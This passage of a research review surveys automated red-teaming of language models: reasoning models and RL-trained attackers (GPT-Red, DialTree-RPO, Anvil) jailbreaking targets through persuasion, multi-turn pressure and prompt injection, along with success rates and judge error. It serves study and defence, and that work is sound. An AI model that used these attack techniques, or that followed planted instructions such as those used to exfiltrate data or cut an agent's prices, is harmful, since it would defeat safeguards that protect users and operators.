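The targets differed even more. With results pooled over the four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B each to 71.43%, GPT-4o to 61.43%, o4-mini to 34.29%, and Llama 3.1 70B to 32.86%. Claude 4 Sonnet gave one to only two requests (2.86%) and refused in half of its replies. The preprint *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude. The overall rate can therefore be near 100% even when one target almost never gives a top-scoring reply.

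Success was rare in every category when each reply was counted separately. The share of replies with the top score ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for those about cybercrime.

The conversations clearly mattered, though. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the 70 requests directly, DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring harmful replies to three of them, and no other target gave more. Results on direct requests were also a poor guide to which models would give way in a conversation. Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average harm score on direct requests, just behind DeepSeek-V3, yet the two were at opposite extremes when an attacker had ten turns.

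### How the attackers failed

Qwen3 235B failed mainly because it revealed its tactics to the target. Despite instructions to conceal them, it often listed the questions it planned to ask or explained its strategy in the message itself, which let the target recognise the attack and refuse. It also confused its role, trying to prevent a jailbreak instead of attempting one, and the conversation moved to safe topics.

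DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped pressing the target after a successful jailbreak. R1 sometimes recognised the jailbreak, cited safety rules and left the conversation, and at other times it just summarised what the target had written. Gemini often thanked the target and asked nothing more. Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for detail, which explains why it has the highest mean harm score in the table even though it succeeded on two fewer requests than R1. For a red team, stopping early is a minor fault, since one success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. Revealing the plan is a worse fault because it prevents the jailbreak from succeeding.

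The attackers mostly used the persuasion techniques their instructions suggested, such as flattery and rapport-building (in 84.75% of messages), an educational or research framing (68.56%) and hypothetical situations (65.67%). When the instructions contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attack did not appear to work. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts, but their attack depended on detailed instructions that they had refined through extensive pretesting. A non-expert could reuse such instructions, but the experiment does not show that a non-expert could write them.

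### Is reasoning essential?

Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether reasoning was responsible for the results by giving the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model chosen because it seldom refuses the attacker's role. Only four of 900 replies reached the top score, and they concluded that advanced reasoning is "indeed essential" for high success rates. This control appears in the journal version but not among the preprint's results.

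Four in 900, or 0.44%, can't be compared directly with 97.14% because the two percentages count different things. The comparable figures for the reasoning attackers are the shares of single replies, which range from 2.31% to 7.89% depending on the topic. These are still about five to eighteen times as high as 0.44%.

The gap could be smaller when measured by request rather than by reply. The 900 replies correspond to ten requests, each tried on nine targets for ten turns. The four top-scoring replies came from one to four of those requests, so V3's success rate on the measure in the table would be between 10% and 40%, far below R1's 90% but perhaps above Qwen3 235B's 12.86%. V3 also had a higher mean harm score than Qwen3 235B, at 0.885 against 0.55. Being a reasoning model was clearly not sufficient for a high success rate, and testing one non-reasoning model on a seventh of the requests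 is not enough to show that it was necessary.

V3 was a good control in that DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model. But R1 could also plan privately, and V3 apparently could not, so anything V3 wrote went to the target. GOAT's attacker, an ordinary model with private notes, did well. Giving V3 private notes too could have separated the effect of training a model to reason from the effect of letting it plan privately.

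### One model with and without reasoning

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary et al., 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in a single small model, Qwen3-8B. The system red-teams agents that use tools such as email, banking and file storage. It first generates a varied set of risky test cases, covering direct misuse and prompt injection. If the agent refuses a case, an attacker reads what the agent did and rewrites the case, up to three times. The success rate is the share of initially refused cases in which the agent then did something unsafe.

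The table gives this rate for agents built on three models. The last three rows come from a separate experiment that varied the information the attacker, DeepSeek-R1, received about its earlier attempts.

| Attacker | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 20.7% | 17.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 25.9% | 25.5% | 36.8% |
| R1, three independent tries | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
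| R1, shown its earlier attempts and told that they failed | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| R1, also shown the agent's actions and replies | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate against all three agents by 5 to 14 percentage points. Judging from the published totals, each agent initially refused roughly 130 to 190 of the 384 cases, so the gains amount to about 10 to 18 cases per agent. Without reasoning, the model still achieved 63% to 80% of the success rate it had with reasoning. This suggests that reasoning helps a small attacker model but isn't required.

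The rows for R1 show how much an attacker gains from reading the replies, a question the experiments on PAIR left open. Three independent tries achieved between two-thirds and nearly nine-tenths of the full success rate. Showing R1 its failed attempts added 2 to 12 points, and showing it what the agent had done added another 5 to 8. So for every agent, R1 did better when it saw the response than when it knew only that its attempts had failed. R1 could reason in all three conditions, so these rows measure the value of the information, not of a written diagnosis.

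Structuring the attacker's reasoning also helped. Zhou and colleagues told R1 to work through four topics in order: what the test case involves, why earlier attempts failed, which strategies to use next and how to carry them out. This raised its success rate by an average of 5.5 points across five set-ups (the three agents, plus two of them again with a prompt that stressed safety). R1 also wrote slightly less.

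They then trained Qwen3-8B on R1's successful attacks, varying how the training examples presented R1's reasoning. Trained on the finished attacks alone, the model averaged 36.4% over the same five set-ups. Including structured summaries of R1's reasoning raised the average to 48.1%. Examples with R1's raw reasoning were more than three times as long and gave only 37.9%, although they came from different runs, so the attacks also differed. This suggests that more reasoning is not always better, and much of R1's may have been noise for this purpose. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the small model averaged 51.2%, about the same as R1 with the four-part structure (50.7%), at roughly an eightieth of R1's size.

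### Which models make capable attackers

Many commercial models refuse at first to attack another model. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, a Scale AI study, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) got most of the models they tried to act as attackers, then compared their ability. The attacks ran in cycles. In each cycle, the attacker planned, held a short conversation with the target, received a judge's verdict with reasons, and wrote an analysis of what to improve. All its failures with the current strategy stayed in its context for the next cycle. This process let the non-reasoning attackers reason in writing before and after each conversation, which DeepSeek-V3 could not do in Hagendorff and colleagues' control.

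For each of 200 harmful requests, an attacker could go through ten cycles with a strategy of its own choice. If those failed, it had ten more with each of eight strategies written by experienced human red teamers, for a maximum of 90 conversations per request. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, succeeded on 97.5% of requests against GPT-4o, about the same rate as human experts. o3 was the best attacker against the more robust Claude Sonnet 3.5, succeeding on 60.5% of requests. The three reasoning models were stronger attackers overall than the three non-reasoning ones, and their success rates rose faster from cycle to cycle.

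Some non-reasoning models also did well. In a preliminary test on 50 requests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded on almost all requests against GPT-4o, while Claude Haiku 3.5 never exceeded 20%. GPT-4o was willing to play the attacker but wrote poor attacks. Kritz and colleagues concluded that non-reasoning models are good at carrying out human-written strategies, which helped most against Sonnet 3.5, the harder target. This suggests that reasoning isn't essential, at least when an ordinary model has room to plan and some human ideas.

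DeepSeek-R1, the attacker with the highest success rate in the Hagendorff study, refused to act as an attacker here. In its chain of thought, it treated the harmful request as something the user wanted R1 itself to do. Kritz and colleagues had developed their instructions on Sonnet 3.5 and thought that R1 might need different ones. Qwen3 235B's role confusion may also be due to the instructions. A ranking of attackers partly reflects how well one set of instructions suits each model, so a poor result is weak evidence that a model is harmless as an attacker.

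The cycles also provide some evidence that the attackers learned from their failures. No attacker produced a useful attack in the first cycle, before any contact with the target, and later cycles should have gone just as badly if the attackers had learned nothing. PAIR had most of its successes early, but its attacker started from hand-written example attacks and mostly faced weaker targets. Running the experiment without memory between cycles would have tested the effect of memory directly.

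Kritz and colleagues first let attackers judge their own success, which produced many false positives, so they moved the verdict to a separate judge. They also had o3 recheck every reported success with a prompt that the attackers never saw, in case an attacker had learned to satisfy the first judge without causing real harm. Attackers also drifted away from the goal in long conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with three turns and Sonnet 3.5 with six, and both got worse with more.

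### Richer feedback for a weaker attacker

Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, use "reasoning" in another sense. Their attackers, Vicuna and Mixtral, are not reasoning models. The reasoning takes place in a search around them, which uses a more detailed signal than success or failure. For a prompt $x$, the search computes a loss

$$L(x) = -\log \Pr\nolimits_T(y^* \mid x),$$

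where $y^*$ is a phrase that would open a compliant reply. The lower the loss, the more likely the target $T$ is to begin by agreeing. Two refused prompts look the same to a judge that answers yes or no, but their losses can show that one came closer.

In each round, the attacker writes 16 prompts, and a program sorts them by loss. A second copy of the model reads the sorted list and explains what the better prompts have in common. A third copy uses this explanation to revise the attacker's instructions. The search repeats the last two steps to get eight sets of revised instructions, keeps the most promising sets from all rounds, and returns to an older set if the new ones are worse. Fifteen rounds take 240 queries to the target, plus well over a thousand loss calculations.

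The new search helped the weaker attacker most. Against Llama 3 8B, on 50 requests, Vicuna succeeded on 20% with PAIR, 18% with TAP and 64% with the new search. Mixtral, the stronger model, succeeded on 66%, 76% and 88%. Better feedback and more computation therefore brought Vicuna almost level with Mixtral using PAIR. Extra rounds alone would probably not have done this. When Sabbaghi and colleagues ran PAIR for 15 rounds against Llama 2, it found only two jailbreaks after the third round, or 11% of its total. Their own method found 37% of its jailbreaks after that point.

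To test whether the explanations mattered, they gave the explaining model the prompts in the wrong order, so that it drew false lessons from them. They used ten requests on which the attack had already succeeded after at least one round of feedback. The attack succeeded on five with the order reversed and on four with it shuffled. This supports the value of accurate feedback, but less strongly than a fall from ten to five suggests, because the requests were chosen for having succeeded. A repeat run with the correct order might have failed on some of them too. About half of the attacks succeeded despite misleading feedback, perhaps because the attacker still got many varied tries.

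Outsiders normally cannot read the probabilities needed to compute the loss on a closed model, so Sabbaghi and colleagues computed it on three open models and sent the closed target every prompt the search produced. This succeeded on 56% of requests against o1-preview, an early reasoning model, compared with 16% for PAIR and 20% for TAP. The search never used o1-preview's replies, so here a detailed signal from substitute models was more useful than the target's refusals.

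More accurate feedback does not always lead to better attacks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and varied the model that judged the replies. Stronger judges were better at picking the most promising prompt. But when a separate judge later checked all the replies, the success rate over 25 attempts hardly depended on which judge had given the feedback. This fits with TAP's collapse under a weak judge, where the judge stopped the search too early. It also suggests that these small attackers made little use of the judge's feedback.

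### Alignment regression

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude from their results that successive generations of more capable models may weaken alignment overall, because people can use the newer models' reasoning against the safeguards of older, less capable ones. They call this effect "alignment regression" and say that their experiments document it. They contrast it with the expectation that more capable models will be easier to align.

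The experiments do not really measure such a dynamic, because they compare models in use at about the same time rather than following attackers or targets across generations. The results also do not consistently match capability. Grok 3 Mini did nearly as well as R1, while the large Qwen3 235B mostly failed. Among the targets, Llama 3.1 70B, a non-reasoning model from 2024, resisted about as well as the newer reasoning model o4-mini. The study does establish that several reasoning models from 2025 could defeat the safeguards of other models then in wide use.

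Panfilov and colleagues tested the link between capability and attack success much more directly, in over 600 pairings of attacker and target. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that refusals would not distort the comparison, and had them attack with PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a method based on persuasion. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. The link was strongest for the social-science parts of the test, perhaps because attacking a model and answering social-science questions both draw on an understanding of how people think.

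More capable targets, however, were harder to break. For most targets, success depended on the gap $\delta$ between the attacker's score $a$ and the target's score $t$:

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(s) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $s$ is the success rate of the best attack, with up to 25 attempts per request. The numbers describe the median trend over the targets. For two equally capable models the formula gives a success rate of 31%. An attacker that scores 50% on the test against a target that scores 73% succeeds about 8% of the time, and with the scores swapped it succeeds about 72% of the time.

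This supports one half of the alignment regression claim. A deployed model's safeguards stay the same while attackers improve, so test results from its release date become outdated. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. But they also found that newer and more capable targets generally resisted better, which goes against the idea that alignment deteriorates from one generation to the next. Their attackers were all non-reasoning models, so the study is about general capability and cannot show whether reasoning adds anything.

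Kritz and colleagues' study, in which each model attacked a copy of itself on 50 requests, comes closest to tracking change over time. Over twelve months, the success rate rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models. The capability gap in a self-attack is always zero, so the formula would predict no change. The rise fits the idea of regression better than any result in the Hagendorff study, but it could be because the newer models are better attackers rather than because their safeguards are weaker. GPT-4o's low rate, for instance, is partly due to how badly it attacked.

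Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than the general trend predicted from their capability, even for far stronger attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training explains this, and note that the Llama 2 models were also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models fit the trend again.

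## Training attackers instead of only prompting them (2025–2026)

Most attackers from 2023 to 2025 had fixed weights. What they learned about a target stayed in their context and was lost when the run ended, so they started the next harmful request from the same instructions. Training an attacker by rewarding successful attacks stores what it learns in its weights, so it can use those lessons on later requests. Perez and colleagues had tried this in 2022, but their attacker never saw the target's replies during training and ended up producing variations of a single question.

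Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that developers also need more attacks to train against than human testers and prompted models have supplied. A model trained on those attacks learns to resist their particular patterns but stays vulnerable to an attacker that adapts. At OpenAI, they trained a small GPT-5-series model to keep following its developer's instructions despite later messages meant to override them. They compared three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model that could test its attacks first, and an attacker that trained alongside the target. Training against the third kind improved the target fastest and left it the most robust.

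### What the reward changes

Reinforcement learning adds a slower loop around the usual one of diagnosis and proposal. After a batch of conversations, a program adjusts the attacker's weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(g,\tau)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A_\theta \,\|\, A_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\tau$ is a whole conversation about the goal $g$, and $R$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that the attacker started as, and $\beta$ sets its size.

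A common way to do this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker holds many conversations about the same goal, and the program compares each reward with the group's average. If 8 of 32 conversations succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before any scaling. The program then makes the attacker's words in the successful conversations more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 32 fail, every difference is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal, so training needs a target that sometimes complies.

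The reward covers the whole conversation and doesn't depend on whether the attacker's diagnosis of a failure was right. A wrong diagnosis followed by a message that happens to work earns the same reward as a correct one. An attacker can therefore get better at attacking without getting better at diagnosing its failures.

### DialTree-RPO: rewarding whole conversations

The clearest open example is DialTree-RPO, which Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for multi-turn attacks. After turn $t$, the attacker's state is

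$$s_t = \{g, (c_1, q_1, r_1), \ldots, (c_t, q_t, r_t)\},$$

where $c_i$ is its written reasoning, $q_i$ its message and $r_i$ the target's reply. The target sees only the messages and replies, as in GOAT.

The model first learned to imitate 397 example conversations, complete with reasoning. Without this step it often refused to attack at all. Reinforcement learning on 500 harmful requests followed, with each request growing a tree of conversations:

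1. From each open conversation, the attacker writes four alternative continuations, each with reasoning and a message.
2. The program discards continuations that lack either part or have drifted off topic. If more than 32 remain, it keeps 32 at random.
3. The target answers, and a safety classifier decides whether the reply is harmful. Conversations without a harmful reply continue for up to five turns.
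4. The program rewards each remaining conversation with 1 or 0 and updates the attacker.

DialTree-RPO used its tree only in training, whereas TAP branches and prunes during the attack. In the tests, the attacker had one unbranched conversation of up to five turns for each of 200 new requests, and a reply counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the highest harm score. The table compares DialTree-RPO with PAIR and with X-Teaming, a system of several prompted models that was the best earlier method on average.

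| Target | PAIR | X-Teaming | Imitation only | Imitation, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 48% | 44.5% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 11.5% | 19% | 22% | 86.5% |
| Grok-4 | 8.5% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.5% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 43% | 51% | 81.5% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 3% | 29% | 3% | 53.5% |
| Mean of 12 targets | 17.6% | 37.2% | 37.0% | 81.5% |

Imitation alone made the small attacker as successful as X-Teaming, and training with the reward more than doubled its success rate. The attacker was trained only against Llama 3.2 1B, which is far smaller than most of these targets, so much of what it learned was not specific to one model. It also needed fewer than three messages per request on average, compared with about 40 for PAIR and TAP.

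The 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet is hard to compare with the 2.86% in Hagendorff and colleagues' study because the standards differ. Hagendorff and colleagues required guidance that a layperson could follow, while Guo and colleagues cut most targets' replies off at 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which leaves little room for detailed instructions. The rise from 1.5% to 71% is better evidence of what training adds, because the judge and the requests stayed the same.

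26.1% of the conversations produced a top-scoring reply on the first turn, when the attacker had no feedback to use. By the fourth turn, 60% had done so. Some of the benefit of training therefore comes from a better opening message. Some may come from better use of the replies, although the longer conversation could also explain part of the increase.

Guo and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made the attacker stop following the required format, in which every turn contains written reasoning and a message. Within 40 training steps, nearly every conversation had a turn that lacked one of the two, and the reward fell to almost zero. The likely cause was that penalizing a failed conversation also penalized the markers that label the two parts. Exempting those markers from the penalty kept training stable. The collapse isn't evidence that reasoning makes an attack stronger,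 because the program rejected any turn without reasoning, whatever its message. The study did not test the attacker without reasoning, so its results cannot show how much the reasoning contributes.

Other ablations show that reinforcement learning mattered more than the tree. On five commercial targets, the attacker's average success rate was 35.2% after imitation, 68.7% after reinforcement learning on single conversations, and 77.3% with a small tree. The standard deviation across repeated training runs was 3 to 11 points on these targets, so the tree's nine-point gain is much less certain than the gain from reinforcement learning. Without pruning, success against three open models fell by an average of 25 points. Training on conversations of seven turns worked slightly worse than training on five, perhaps because a single reward at the end gives little indication of which turns were good.

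### GPT-Red: an attacker and its targets train together

OpenAI's GPT-Red applies the same idea on a much larger scale, mostly to prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues use that term for both "direct" injections, which are chat messages that try to override higher-priority instructions, and "indirect" ones, which are planted in material an agent reads.

GPT-Red learned by *self-play*, in which the attacker and its targets improve by competing. In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as making an agent send out private data, and one place to write, such as a single search result or a few unimportant files. It drafts an attack, tries it on the target, reads the result and edits the draft. When it stops revising or runs out of time, it submits one final version. A program rejects attacks that break the rules and inserts the rest into the target's task. Both models are then updated,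 with the attacker rewarded if the final attack works and the target rewarded if it resists and finishes the task.

Trial attacks earn no reward by themselves, so the attacker can use them purely to gather information. In one exercise, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible values into groups and testing which group contained the right one. The attacker could often see more than a real adversary would, including the probabilities the target assigned to words and sometimes a full record of the target's actions.

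With only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues solved this by training it against many targets with different weaknesses. In one run with nine targets, attacks that worked against one often failed against the others, a sign that the attacker had tailored them. When the attacker and the target both trained, the target learned to block one kind of attack, the success rate dipped, and the attacker switched to another kind. An attacker trained against fixed targets did worse on unfamiliar targets than one whose targets trained too.

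The final model started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

### Trained and prompted attackers in the same harness

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Access to the target accounts for part of this gap. A prompted GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single untested attack, and much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red still beat it at the same number of queries, and tended to make more queries. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of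 attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

A smaller test better isolates the effect of training. In three independent runs each, GPT-Red and a frozen GPT-5.5 attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, trying to extract data in ten scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. Both used the same harness, which let them choose the next scenario and carry lessons from one attempt to another. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. GPT-Red also needed fewer tokens.

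Because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and had the same tools and memory, its extra training is the most likely reason for the difference. On the easy scenarios, keeping lessons in context was enough, but on the hard ones it did not make up for the missing training. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the test used only ten scenarios and one target. The test also doesn't show whether the training made GPT-Red better at diagnosing failures or taught it more kinds of attack. If GPT-5.5 kept its usual safety training, that may also have caused some of its stalling. Since both attackers kept their lessons, the comparison doesn't show how much the lessons helped.

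GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and is testing new safeguards.

### Using the attacks to harden GPT-5.6

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's attacks into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for ignoring the planted instructions and completing the user's task. To check that the model's resistance generalized beyond the training examples, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and the entire domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6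 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in these held-out tests, and up to 89% in one. Labelling errors and ambiguous cases made a perfect score impossible in some of the tests.

When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in the competition scenarios, under 4% of its attempts succeeded. This isn't comparable to the 84% for GPT-5.1, which counts scenarios instead of attempts. The clearest before-and-after comparison uses a class of direct injections, discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, that imitate the target's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no rise in refusals of legitimate requests.

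These results show that GPT-5.6 can resist GPT-Red, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, and OpenAI plans to keep training stronger ones. None of the human attacks from the 2025 competition worked on GPT-5.6, but they are an even easier test because they were written for older models and cannot adapt. GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its exposure to GPT-Red, so the controlled experiment with the small model is better evidence that a trained attacker makes adversarial training more effective. This evidence mainly concerns prompt injection, since GPT-Red trained less on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek harmful advice.

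### Replaying old failures

In *Safety Self-Play*, one model plays both sides. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, had a model write a jailbreak for a harmful request and then answer it. A judge scored the answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the two roles received opposite rewards:

$$r^{\text{att}} = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{4}, \qquad r^{\text{def}} = 1 - r^{\text{att}}.$$

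A model trained only on new attacks may forget how to handle old ones, so Wang and colleagues stored failures from both roles. Jailbreaks that succeeded against the defender went into one pool for it to face again, and harmful requests on which the attacker failed went into another for it to retry. They call this "reflective experience replay", but the model retries the case and learns from the reward, without writing any analysis of what went wrong.

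The program chooses which cases to replay by the priority

$$(1 - \bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on case $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the model has replayed it, $N$ is the size of the pool and $c$ is a constant. The first part favours cases that the model still gets wrong, and the second favours cases that it has rarely replayed. A case leaves the pool once its reward is high enough.

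After this training, PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.4% to 2.4%, and TAP's fell from 75.1% to 1.4%. Self-play without replay lowered the rates to 5.5% and 5.2%, so most of the protection came from self-play. Adding replay cut the remaining rates by more than half. The priority formula had mixed effects. On Mistral, three of the six attacks succeeded slightly less often without it.

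After the training, Qwen's score on GSM8K dropped from 91.6% to 87.2%, and Llama 3 8B's from 84.5% to 75.3%. The trained models also refused about a quarter of the safe prompts in a test of excessive caution. Models with four other defences refused more, but Wang and colleagues give no rate for the undefended models, so the increase is unknown.

### Anvil: Claude against Anthropic's safeguards

*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil, Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, which uses Claude both to search for jailbreaks and to design better safeguards. The results that Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives for an unnamed system match those reported for Anvil. That system attacked the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and Anthropic compared it with people who had attacked them for a reward between April and September 2026.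 The comparison covered eight test questions on each of three generations of classifiers. The system found a better jailbreak than the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests ran for weeks or months.

*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that in one contest, the human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions. The article also reports that Anvil broke the cybersecurity safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each. In a third area, Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

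Special attack training may not explain every success of this kind, including Anvil's. 智东西 describes the system as built on Claude, and much of its performance may come from giving a capable general-purpose model good tools and plenty of time. Comparing Anvil with people cannot show whether attack training made a difference. That would require a test like OpenAI's, with a trained and an untrained version of the same model in the same harness.

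Inspired by Anvil, Skye and Eam tried automating the repair of a model's safeguards. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol twelve hours to restore safe behaviour in a version of Gemma 4 12B that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote training conversations, retrained the model and studied the results, then revised its design and started again from the altered version. On questions held back until the end, the share of judgments that found harmful help fell from 71% to 0.2%, compared with 4% for Google's official release. Refusals of harmless questions rose from zero to 7%, above both the official release's 2% and the limit Skye and Eam had set.

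## What iterative attacks achieve against current models (2026)

Few testers can train an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red. Most run an existing method such as PAIR or TAP with an open model as the attacker and count the successful attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026, Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence) applies this approach to three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from malware to dangerous medical advice. The attackers were uncensored open-weight Qwen models that received only the text of the target's replies.

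TAP searched a tree of prompts three levels deep, writing three revisions of each prompt and keeping the best four at each level. That allows at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 queries per search, compared with 400 in the original method. HackAgent's *TAP*, a manual page for the institute's attack tool, lists four parallel searches as the default, but Franco does not state how many ran. PAIR ran eight streams of up to twelve rounds each, for at most 96 queries. The persuasion attack rewrote the request around a persuasion strategy without reading any replies. The static attacks applied six fixed transformations, such as encodings, ciphers and stock role-play templates.

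The table gives the share of attempts that a panel of judges confirmed as jailbreaks.

| Attack | Attacker reads replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (PAIR) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static templates | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The PAIR row is not directly comparable with the others because PAIR covered only 38 of the 55 request subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software bug stopped the run.

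Franco concludes that obfuscation alone no longer works against frontier models. The static attacks did very badly, but their gap with tree search is smaller than it looks in the table, which counts each of the six transformations as a separate attempt. The 80 successes against Opus 4.8, for example, are a share of 46,956 attempts. The static attacks succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5. Tree search's success rate per request was at least 8 times as high against Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as high against Fable 5. Using the static attacks' rates per attempt instead gives ratios of about 50 and 140.

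The result also does not extend to every attack that ignores the target's replies. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), the data company Scale AI describes sending six models 1,849 single-turn prompts, all written by people and none revised after a refusal. One open-weight model gave a harmful answer to 44% of them, and the rates for the closed frontier models ranged from under 1% to just under 16%.

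### An attack without feedback

How much a search adds to a single good framing depends heavily on the target. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded on 597 requests without using the model's replies, compared with 685 for tree search. Against Fable 5, persuasion almost never worked, and tree search succeeded twelve times as often.

Franco calls the persuasion attack "one-shot", but it may have made several attempts per request. According to HackAgent's *PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts)*, the tool by default tries up to five persuasion techniques per request and stops at the first success. Franco does not report the setting used. Either way, the attack did not use refusals to refine its prompts.

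Franco also reports that "feedback-driven" attacks account for 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks against Opus 4.8 and 97% against Fable 5, but excluding persuasion lowers these shares to 76% and 92%. Much of the gap between the top and bottom rows of the table may come from how the attacks disguise a request. A model that writes a plausible context for a request does much better than a program that encodes it, even when neither receives a reply.

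### How judging changes the answer

Franco used a fast automatic scorer to judge every reply, steer the search and stop it at the first apparent success. Five models from different companies then rechecked each apparent success, which counted only if at least four rated the reply harmful.

Only 15.5% of the PAIR successes that the scorer flagged against Opus 4.8 were confirmed. Since 333 were confirmed, the scorer must have flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 attempts. Its flags alone would give a success rate of 49%, while the confirmed rate was 7.66%. For tree search, 54.4% of the flagged successes against Opus 4.8 were confirmed, as were 59.9% against Fable 5 and 93.8% against Fable 5.1.

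A judge can perform well in validation and still produce this many false successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected success rate for single attempts as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Take a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. If half of the replies are harmful, 95% of its flags are correct. If only 2% are harmful, 27% are. The same judge becomes less trustworthy as the targets become safer.

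Long searches make false successes more likely because each additional reply could be misjudged. If 1% of failed replies are wrongly scored as successes and errors are independent, a run of 96 failed prompts has a 62% chance of producing at least one false success.

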